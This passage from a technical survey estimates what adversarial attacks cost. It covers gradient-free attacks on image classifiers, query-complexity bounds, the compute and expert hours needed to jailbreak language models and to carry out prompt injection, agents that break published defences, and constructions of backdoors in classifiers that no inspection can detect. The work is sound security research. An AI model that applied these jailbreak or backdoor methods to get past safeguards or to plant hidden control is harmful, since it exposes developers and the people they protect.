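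## How much cost obfuscated gradients add to an attack

Most of the broken defences took extra work to break. Attackers had to run more steps, average over more random draws or think of a new method. A defence that relies on difficulty needs this extra work to be enormous, and we can estimate its size fairly well with simple arithmetic.

An attacker who takes more steps, restarts more often, averages more samples or sends more queries fools more inputs. The share of inputs an attack fools can therefore be plotted against the computation and queries it uses. On Mądry and colleagues' digit network, the share of misclassified digits more than doubled when the attack used 2,000 gradients per image instead of one.

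When more computation stops improving an attack, that shows only that this particular attack is near its limit. Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent gain from averaging more than 100 random draws at each step when they attacked the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence. But they had already cut its accuracy sharply, before any averaging, by computing the attack on a copy of the defence without CrossMax.

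### Computation, queries, memory and labour

An attack requires computation on each image, queries if somebody else runs the model, enough memory to compute gradients, and labour to invent the method. The attacker must repeat the computation and any queries for every new image unless an earlier result can be reused. The method only has to be invented once, because other attackers can copy the code.

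Memory is the easiest requirement to reduce. The diffusion model mentioned earlier, which needed up to 25 gigabytes for five steps, would need about 250 gigabytes for fifty. Gradient checkpointing can reduce this to little more than the memory for one step, but it requires a second forward pass. Since a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, this increases the total time by about a third.

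### An upper bound when the scores are visible

Suppose a defence hides a useful gradient but still shows the model's scores. The attacker can measure each entry of the gradient by moving one input a small distance $h$ up and then down:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change to input $i$ alone. This is the method of finite differences.

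A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 inputs. Estimating one gradient with two model evaluations per input takes 6,144 evaluations, so 100 steps of projected gradient descent take 614,400. An attacker with ordinary gradients needs one forward and one backward pass per step, which is equivalent to about three evaluations, or 300 for the whole attack. Hiding the gradient therefore multiplies the computation by about 2,000.

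If a graphics processor can run this classifier 10,000 times a second, the longer attack takes about a minute per image. Cryptographers would count the factor of 2,048 as 11 extra key bits. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which raises the factor to about 100,000, or 17 bits. The factor grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, while each extra key bit doubles the work of a brute-force search. The defender would need images with about $5 \times 10^{38}$ inputs to get the protection of a 128-bit key this way.

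The calculation assumes that the model returns the same scores for the same input, with enough digits to show a small change, and that the loss is smooth. In k-Winners-Take-All the true gradient is itself misleading, so very precise finite differences would only reproduce it.

### Random directions and random squares

An attacker usually doesn't need every entry of the gradient. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which changes all of an input's coordinates at once.

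1. Toss a coin for each input, and write the results as a list $v$ of 1s and −1s.
2. Evaluate the loss at $x + \delta v$ and at $x - \delta v$, and divide the difference by $2\delta$. This gives the slope in the direction $v$.
3. Multiply the slope by $v$ to get a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, average the estimates and take a step. Then project back into the allowed region.

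Each estimate is right on average but very noisy. If the loss is linear with $d$ inputs, the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an average over $n$ directions is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/n}}.$$

With 3,072 inputs and 128 directions, this is 0.2, so a single step makes a fifth as much progress as a step of the same length along the true gradient. But the noise differs from step to step and mostly cancels, so after 100 steps the total movement has a cosine of 0.9 with the true gradient. This takes 25,600 evaluations, a twenty-fourth of what finite differences would have taken. Real losses aren't linear, so the saving will vary.

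Random directions also work where the loss has jumps, because $\delta$ can be large enough to span many of them. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each photograph as a JPEG before classifying it, a step with no usable gradient. The defence kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier, with changes of up to 2 brightness levels. SPSA on the whole system reduced this to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues used the same type of search to smooth k-Winners-Take-All from outside, but they needed much more computation, with two million evaluations per image, or a little over three minutes at the assumed speed.

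SPSA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%, but the attack took a lot of computation because PixelDefend runs a long clean-up on every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that a search using more computation might find still more adversarial examples. A slow defence slows the attacker's queries and ordinary classifications by the same factor, so the defender gains no relative advantage.

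Some attacks don't estimate gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposed picking a random square in the image, moving its pixels to the edge of the perturbation budget, and keeping the change if the scores get worse for the defender. On ImageNet, this needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind. It sometimes also beat white-box gradient attacks, which suggests that those attacks were far from optimal. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on strong defences, notes that the method may need many queries for complex images and may be inefficient when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

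### When the model shows only a label

If a service returns only the predicted label, a small change to the image almost never changes that label, so finite differences are almost always zero. The attacker can instead work at the boundary between two labels, where a small change can alter the prediction.

A decision-based attack starts from any image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else. The attacker searches the straight line between the two images by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten queries locate the boundary between the right and wrong labels to within a thousandth of the line's length. From there, the attacker tries small random changes and checks the label each one produces. The attacker averages the changes, with a minus sign for those that produce the right label, to estimate the boundary's direction. The attacker then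 moves along the boundary towards the original image and repeats these steps.

Each answer now contains a single bit, but if the boundary is flat and the attacker is exactly on it, the formula for the cosine changes only by replacing $d/n$ with about $1.6\,d/n$. With 128 directions, the cosine drops from 0.20 to 0.16. Curved boundaries and repeated searches for the boundary increase the number of queries needed. Croce and colleagues' successful label-only attack on a test-time defence used 10,000 queries per image.

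These methods all need the output to change as the attacker gets closer to an adversarial example. They would fail against the classifier with the hashed 128-bit string, because its output stays the same until every bit matches.

### The cost of randomness

An attacker facing a randomised defence has to average gradients over many random draws. Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps with 100 draws each, or 40,000 gradients per image. That is 400 times as many as a 100-step attack needs on a model without randomness, which is equivalent to adding about nine bits to the length of a key.

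The defender can increase the computation an attack needs by adding more noise, since averaging out noise ten times as large takes a hundred times as many draws. But the same noise also affects the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, which limits how much the defender can add.

When a defence combines randomness with hidden gradients, finite differences with 400 steps and 100 draws would take about 246 million evaluations, or nearly seven hours per image at the assumed speed. An attacker can avoid many of these evaluations by using random directions, because a single average reduces both the noise from the directions and the noise from the defence.

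Randomness can also help an attacker. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. If the model labels that image correctly with probability $p$ each time, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.98$, the chance that it labels all of a hundred submissions correctly is only 13%. This attacker doesn't have to optimise anything or see any scores. To keep the chance of an error below 1% over a million tries, the defender needs an error probability below about one in a hundred million per try.

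Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One study compared it with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. The random version's accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's stayed level. The random version did worse at every number of copies tested, including the 100 its designers used.

This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of randomness. If the noise is fixed, a persistent attacker would alter the image slightly on each try rather than resubmit it unchanged and, if the noise pattern leaked, could test the changes privately. Fresh randomness prevents the attacker from knowing in advance that a particular image will work, but this is useful only if the chance of an error on each try is already tiny.

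Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness makes it harder to compute an adversarial example. They ran projected gradient descent on the random and fixed versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more noisy copies of the input. For a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, they were nearly identical. DiffPure, the diffusion defence, had 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched the random version.

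They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. Still, the 21 points lost with a single noise pattern show that varying the noise hindered this attack. Lee and Kim's stronger attack later showed that the 88% was too high. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness in white-box defences where possible, partly because a deterministic model is much easier to test.

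### Spreading one search over many victims

All these figures are per image, and attackers can often reduce them by reusing work across images. In one common transfer attack, the attacker sends a batch of inputs to the target model, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, and computes adversarial examples on the substitute with ordinary gradients. Many of these also fool the target. Once the substitute is trained, attacking further images requires no more queries to the target.

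A universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes a model misclassify many different images when added to them, spreads the attack's computation over more images. If finding one takes 614,400 evaluations and it works on a million images, the search takes about 0.6 evaluations per image, which is less than the one evaluation the defender needs to classify each image.

But transfer is unreliable. *ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack that estimates gradients from scores, and found that this attack succeeded more often than a substitute-model attack and needed smaller changes. It also matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, though with more iterations. Uesato and colleagues point out that transfer depends on how similar the substitute and target models are. The image-cleaning network that withstood a transfer attack but not a direct one is an extreme case. *Current State of AI Agent Security*,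 a talk on a large attack competition, reported that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred among language-model agents, depending on the model.

Neither the defender nor the attacker can therefore rely on the outcome of transfer. But an attacker with many potential victims can accept a low success rate. If one search produces an image that fools 15% of other models, an attacker who tries it on at least seven of them needs, on average, less than one search per fooled model.

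### What a limit on queries can guarantee

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit how many queries each account makes. If the limit were 1,000 a day, the finite-difference attack on one small image would take 614 days with one account, or one day with 614 accounts. The SPSA attack would take 26 days with one account.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries any attacker must make. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. The model answers each query with one of two labels. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can, with 99% probability over the choice of training set, cause at least half the errors that a fully informed attacker could.

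Their general lower bound comes from counting.

1. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker has seen one of at most $2^q$ possible records, so the procedure can lead to at most $2^q$ different attacks.
2. Suppose that no single attack works on more than a share $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced.
3. Together, these attacks cover at most a share $2^q s$ of the classifiers. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs $2^q s \ge 0.99$, which means at least $\log_2(0.99/s)$ queries.

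If each attack works on at most one in a million possible classifiers, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. A less predictable decision boundary makes this fraction, $s$, smaller and raises the minimum number of queries.

The best guarantee they prove is for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. The boundary between the segments wiggles depending on where the nearby training points fall, so an attacker can't infer its shape in one place from its shape in another. An attacker who wants to cause nearly as many errors as possible therefore needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the classifier used a straight boundary instead, the attacker could work out the whole line by finding two points on it with two binary searches.

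They also studied the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with a network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. In a simplified model, where all the errors form one cap in a random position, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the dimension $d$. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, and expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough, because it takes roughly that many numbers to describe the ellipsoid. In 500 dimensions, ignoring constants, the attacker would therefore need between 500 and 250,000 queries. A finite-difference attacker needs about 500 for a single step.

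Another of their theorems links the guarantee to accuracy. It assumes that no input near the data is much more error-prone than average across the possible training sets. If the model errs on a share $\delta$ of ordinary inputs and an unlimited attacker could fool it on a share $\eta$, the attacker needs at least

$$\log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

queries, where $C$ measures how far the most error-prone input exceeds $\delta$. Taking $C = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a model with 1% error is guaranteed to withstand only about four queries. Gilmer and colleagues' ellipsoid network had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, and even that guarantees only about 64.

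Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that works with any classifier by adding randomness to its decision boundary, which at most doubles its error rate. An attack is guaranteed to need on the order of $\varepsilon/(\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon')$ queries, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the classes, $d$ is the number of inputs and $\varepsilon'$ is the perturbation budget. For 3,072 inputs and a budget one thousandth of the distance between the classes, this is about 18 queries, ignoring constants.

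These are lower bounds, and real attacks may need far more queries. Głuch and Urbanke write that a general defence with a guarantee exponential in $d$ would arguably solve the problem, but they don't have one. Their bounds also apply to attacks on the whole distribution, so an attacker who wants to fool the model on one image might need fewer queries. The protection depends on the attacker not knowing the model's details, so it disappears if the weights leak, even if the attacker has only a slow computer.

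### The labour of inventing an attack

For many published defences, the main resource needed to break them was the time of experts who worked out how. This time is hard to express in operations, and the amount needed has been falling. Zhang and colleagues needed only known techniques, and they describe breaking a defence as mainly a matter of applying them rigorously. Picking the right tool still takes skill. In *AttackBench*, Cinà et al. compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in over 800 configurations and found that only a few outperformed all the others.

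*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work language models can do by themselves. It contains 51 real-world defences, with the researchers' released code, and 24 textbook defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a standard perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

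In the final published results, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the textbook ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke almost as many of the textbook defences (75%) but only 13% of the real-world ones.

The first version of the benchmark paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where an earlier agent got stuck. Of the 51 real-world defences, the agent got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 of those differentiable, got a one-step attack to work on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to follow, including 20 where it couldn't get the defence to run in the required form. None of the models tested for that paper broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions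 that didn't exist in it. Once the agent had a defence running, most failures involved gradients that it couldn't compute or that didn't point in a useful direction, so obfuscated gradients did hinder it.

Depending on the model, the attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and a run through all 75 defences took between 24 and 56 hours on one graphics processor. A success doesn't always mean the defence is definitively broken, because Carlini, Rando and colleagues may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much.

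These scores are from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, but nobody seems to have published results for newer models. Anthropic tested models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known software vulnerabilities. It found that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on a harder stage of the attack. Agents can also invent methods, and in *Claudini* (2026) they devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones.

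## What it costs to attack a language model

A language model processes and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of roughly 30,000 to 150,000. Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to answer one anyway. Unlike someone altering a photograph, a jailbreaker usually doesn't have to stay close to a normal input. The perturbation budget instead limits how many tokens the attacker may add, and often the only limit is the resources the attacker is willing to use.

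Searching for an adversarial input is harder in text than in images. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and everything after that is smooth, so a useful gradient exists. But the attacker can't move a token slightly in the direction of the gradient. They can only swap it for another token, whose embedding may be far away, and the gradient is reliable only for small changes. It might predict that one swap lowers the loss by 0.5 and another by 0.3, when in fact the first raises the loss and only the second lowers it. The attacker therefore gets only hints from the gradient about which swaps to try, but needs them because twenty tokens from a list of 50,000 allow about $10^{94}$ combinations.

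### A test with known answers

In 2023 the difficulty of computing attacks looked like robustness. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, ran two leading text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot whose training discouraged toxic language. Allowed to choose thirty tokens, the better attack made Vicuna produce a given toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases, compared with 84% for GPT-2, an older model without such training.

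Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, they built tests that were certain to have a solution.

1. Take a piece of text that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, it writes "Obama".
2. Put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of the text, or a random million if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 writes next.
3. Choose the rarest continuation as the target. If the earlier text opened a bracket, for instance, GPT-2 may close it after "Barack".
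4. Give the attack the same number of tokens and see whether it finds any sequence that produces the target.

The tests were built so that brute force solved all of them, which made the true risk 100%. The better attack solved 11.1% and the other 3.1%. The better attack therefore fell 89 percentage points short of the true risk, a gap that Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the two attacks still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

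The targets had a probability of about one in a million, and a million short runs of a model as small as GPT-2 take little compute. A brute-force search was therefore feasible, and the attacks failed because of their method. But brute force isn't a practical attack on a chatbot, because a random string may produce a particular harmful answer far less often than once in a million tries.

In models that accept images as well as text, an image enters the language model as a list of embeddings that the attacker can adjust smoothly. Carlini and colleagues attacked four such systems using projected gradient descent with at most 500 steps, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too.

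Later that year, Zou and colleagues published such an attack, called greedy coordinate gradient. It uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best one. In later tests, ten steps were enough to jailbreak a model with half a billion parameters on 99% of harmful requests.

### Counting operations

Those later tests come from Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, who wanted to know what a jailbreak costs as well as how often it works. They count arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about

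$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. They compared three attacks:

- The gradient attack is greedy coordinate gradient. Each step tests 128 swaps and computes a gradient, which takes about as much work as 131 runs of the model. With 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, that is about 180 trillion operations.
- The rewriting attack uses another language model, with 7 billion parameters, to reword the request after each failure.
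- The template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made forms, picked at random, so each try costs little more than an ordinary answer.

The count also includes the operations used by a judge, a language model that decides whether each answer was harmful. For every limit on the number of tries, up to ten, they plotted the share of requests the attack had got the model to answer against the average number of operations per request. They call this a risk-compute curve. The table shows how many trillions of operations per request it took for each of nine models' curves to reach 50%. The 200 requests come from HarmBench, a standard collection. A second collection of 100 requests gave very similar rankings.

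| Model | Gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, before any training to follow instructions | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
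| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 after training on people's preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 after training on tasks with checkable answers | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the cost of the gradient attack rose 20-fold and the cost of templates less than threefold. In absolute terms both are tiny. A processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would need 4 seconds for 400 trillion and about a quarter of a second for 22.8 trillion. (The real experiments were slower. Ten steps of the gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request.)

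Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the model's size. A model with 14 times as many parameters needs 14 times as many operations for every run, so only a factor of about 1.4 comes from a longer search. The defender's computation for each ordinary answer also rises 14-fold. A 250-token answer from the largest Qwen2.5 model takes about 3.5 trillion operations. The gradient attack therefore takes as much computation as about 114 ordinary answers, which is equivalent to a 7-bit key, and the template attack takes as much as about seven.

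The template figures are less reliable than the others. They include the judge, which uses the same amount of compute whatever the size of the target, so they partly hide how compute grows with target size. Ehghaghi and colleagues' own formula gives 32 trillion operations for a judge with 8 billion parameters to process 2,000 tokens, which is more than the total they report for the template attack on any Qwen model. The absolute figures can't all be right, though the ranking of the three attacks is probably correct.

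Extra safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to the rewriting attack but less resistant to the gradient attack. The cost of the rewriting attack rose by about 40%, and its success rate after ten tries fell from 98% to 75%. The cost of the gradient attack fell, and the share of requests on which it succeeded rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the extra training used attacks in natural language, while the gradient attack produces strings unlike anything in that training.

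An attacker who can choose will use the working attack that needs the least compute, so the lowest figure in each row is the compute needed to attack the model. For Qwen3, the extra training raised it by 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. For Tulu 3, it was highest after training on example answers, then halved over the next two stages as the developers trained for other goals. For the safety-trained Qwen3 model, the compute needed also varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

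The tenth model, a Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, was attacked as if its weights were unavailable. Attack strings computed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and reused on the Qwen3 worked on 15% of requests. Further steps on the small model soon stopped helping, so in this case more computation couldn't make up for the mismatch between the models.

Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt the three attacks to any particular defence. "Not reached" means only that ten tries, very few for a gradient search, weren't enough.

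### What adversarial training costs as models grow

The defender's effort matters as much as the attacker's. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates how much adversarial training a language model needs as it gets larger. It uses data from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to classify text. Canale registered the analysis publicly before looking at any outcomes, which rules out choosing the method to suit the result.

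The main task was spotting spam. Canale added up the computation spent on adversarial training until greedy coordinate gradient, with 128 steps, fooled the model on at most 10% of inputs. This cost grew as

$$N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much adversarial training. Its original training took ten times as much computation, so the defence's share of the total fell, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks the exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49, one of them too uncertain to classify.

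The result is encouraging for defenders, but it has weaknesses. Small models went through up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only five, which probably made the exponent look too low. For the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The attacker also stayed the same throughout, and training and testing used the same attack. According to Canale's summary of earlier work, Howe and colleagues found that attacks gain more from extra computation than adversarial training does.

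When the models trained against RandomToken, a weaker attack, none reached the target on any task. The stronger attack still succeeded on at least 15% to 35% of inputs, depending on the task, no matter how long the models trained. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All had failed in a similar way.

### More computation for each answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. This might help against attacks because, in theory, a defender who computes after the input arrives can sometimes need less computation than the attacker. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), without training the models against the attacks.

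In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage written by the attacker. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer. Longer passages and repeated tries helped the attacker, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. The same happened in most tests of prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page that the model reads.

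Forty people also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three levels in between differed little from one another. Doubling the attempts is equivalent to adding one bit to a cryptographic key. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

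More reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could reword a harmful request until it looked like a legitimate question, and it succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. An attacker who had the model's weights and could set enough embeddings directly also kept succeeding. Images altered to fool other models kept working too, and McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the images' success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less, although a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.

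Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in smaller open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. If tries were independent, an attacker would need four on average instead of about one and a half, while the defender would do up to 160 times as much reasoning. For openly harmful requests, more reasoning made almost no difference.

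The benefit also depends on hiding the reasoning. If each token has a small chance $p$ of containing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

If each token of reasoning independently has a one in ten thousand chance of revealing forbidden text, the chance of at least one leak is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. Such leaks matter if the forbidden text is a password or a dangerous recipe, but much less if the attacker wants the model to take some action, because what the model writes in its reasoning need not affect what it does.

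McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps a model resist attack only if the model is already robust enough to make sense of the altered input. They used projected gradient descent to attack models that describe images. In the prompt, they told the models to trust a written description over the picture, and they repeated the description to add computation. Fooling an adversarially trained model took an average of 25 steps without the instruction, 51 with the description given once and 63 with it given five times. Fooling an ordinary model took 6 steps without the instruction and 7 with five copies of the description. The robust model gained more, but most of its gain came from the first copy, and even five copies made the attack only about two and a half times as long.

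### Expert hours and dollars

The strongest commercial models have more protection than the small models in these experiments, including separate systems that monitor conversations. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four types of automated attack with 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed templates for disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. Attacking these models therefore usually takes more effort than applying a simple template, which was enough for the models Ehghaghi and colleagues tested.

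For such systems, an attack may mainly require an expert's time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes to break, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and a new method. That is a roughly 40-fold increase, equivalent to adding about five bits to a cryptographic key, but the attack still took only about one working day.

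AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) put the time needed to jailbreak a model at 5 hours for biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily, and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the models in one public competition, a capability score explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort each company put into its defences.

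In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. The $14,000 figure applies only to the attacks that FAR.AI ran.

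### Deterrence by cost

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders don't need perfect robustness and should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, who have limited budgets and want a return on what they spend. This standard is much easier to meet than computational robustness. A fraudster who expects to make $200 from a jailbreak won't pay $14,000 for it, even though that sum is trivial compared with the cost of breaking a cipher.

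A company that runs its own model can also force attackers to repeat their work by banning accounts that keep trying and fixing each jailbreak it learns about. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of a ban, the increase from 11 to 22.6 attempts that Zaremba and colleagues measured would raise an attacker's chance of being banned from about 10% to about 20%.

AISI gives another reason to make attacks harder, which is to gain time. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability eventually reaches people who use no safeguards. On this argument, strong defences on the best models are worth having even if they will eventually fail, because they can delay this and give governments and companies time to prepare.

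Deterrence depends on the attacker's payoff as well as the cost, and payoffs vary greatly. For a well-funded group planning a chemical or biological attack, $14,000 is a small expense, so a price of this size does least to deter the attacks that developers most want to prevent.

Attackers can also share a jailbreak and split the cost of finding it. A company can limit this by fixing the flaw quickly, but nobody can fix every copy of a model whose weights are public. Attackers can also switch models. When one model can be broken for under $300, a cost of $14,000 to break another protects only against requests that the first model can't handle.

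The cost of an attack can also fall suddenly. In early 2023, text attacks missed almost nine in ten solutions that were known to exist, but within months anyone with a model's weights could use a better method. AI agents have since begun to invent attacks themselves, so past costs are weak evidence of future ones. The largest recorded costs are for experts' time, and these are the costs that automation is most likely to reduce.

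Finally, some harms may be too large for deterrence to be enough. Carlini and colleagues mention researchers who think a sufficiently advanced model could threaten humanity's existence. If those researchers are right, a single successful attack could be devastating, even if nearly every other attacker were deterred.

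## When hardness works against the defender

Defenders also search for adversarial examples, which they use to test a model, train it and recognise altered inputs. All of this becomes harder if the search is hard for everyone. If one person has a secret shortcut, the difficulty also keeps defenders from seeing what that person can do.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, how the company could deliver an accurate classifier but keep a key to it. With the key, the company can alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants. This hidden control is called a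 backdoor, and it is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. For photographs, it could go like this.

1. Split each image into a short field, such as the lowest binary digits of 512 colour values, and a message, which is everything else.
2. Build a signature check into the classifier, using the public verification key.
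3. If the field contains a valid signature of the message, return the wrong label. Otherwise, return the original classifier's answer.

The trainer keeps the signing key. To fool the classifier on an image, the trainer signs the message and writes the signature into the field, which changes no colour value by more than one brightness level. Ordinary images almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the two classifiers differ, even by reading the code.

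The classifier with the hashed 128-bit string worked similarly, but a single leaked string was enough to fool it on every image. Here each image needs its own signature, so someone who has seen many altered images still can't alter a new one to fool the classifier.

If the original classifier had no adversarial examples, the new one has one near every input, but only the trainer can find them. The new classifier therefore meets the definition of computational robustness. The security game assumes that the challenger who trains the model is honest, and does not cover what the challenger might remember afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this construction creates adversarial examples using signatures, which Garg and colleagues had used to block them.

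### Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights

A bank that inspects the signature version can see that it contains a signature check, which is suspicious in a loan classifier. The white-box version has no such visible part. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

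An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each $b_i$ at random, then trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer changes only how they draw the $g_i$. These vectors still look normally distributed, but there is a secret vector $k$ for which every product $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the total. This holds for any weights, so the backdoor works even if the trainer chose them with a method meant to make the classifier robust.

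To notice the tampering, the bank would have to detect that the vectors cluster at regular intervals along one unknown direction. This is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that it is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The guarantee therefore assumes that even quantum computers can't solve such lattice problems in polynomial time. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, which relies on a different assumption.

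In the white-box version, anyone who sees an image before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$, and then fool the classifier on any input. The construction also covers only networks whose first layer stays random, whereas training an ordinary deep network adjusts every layer. In 2022 nobody had a backdoor that was both undetectable to someone reading the weights and impossible to copy from examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues left this as an open question.

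### What undetectable backdoors mean for testing

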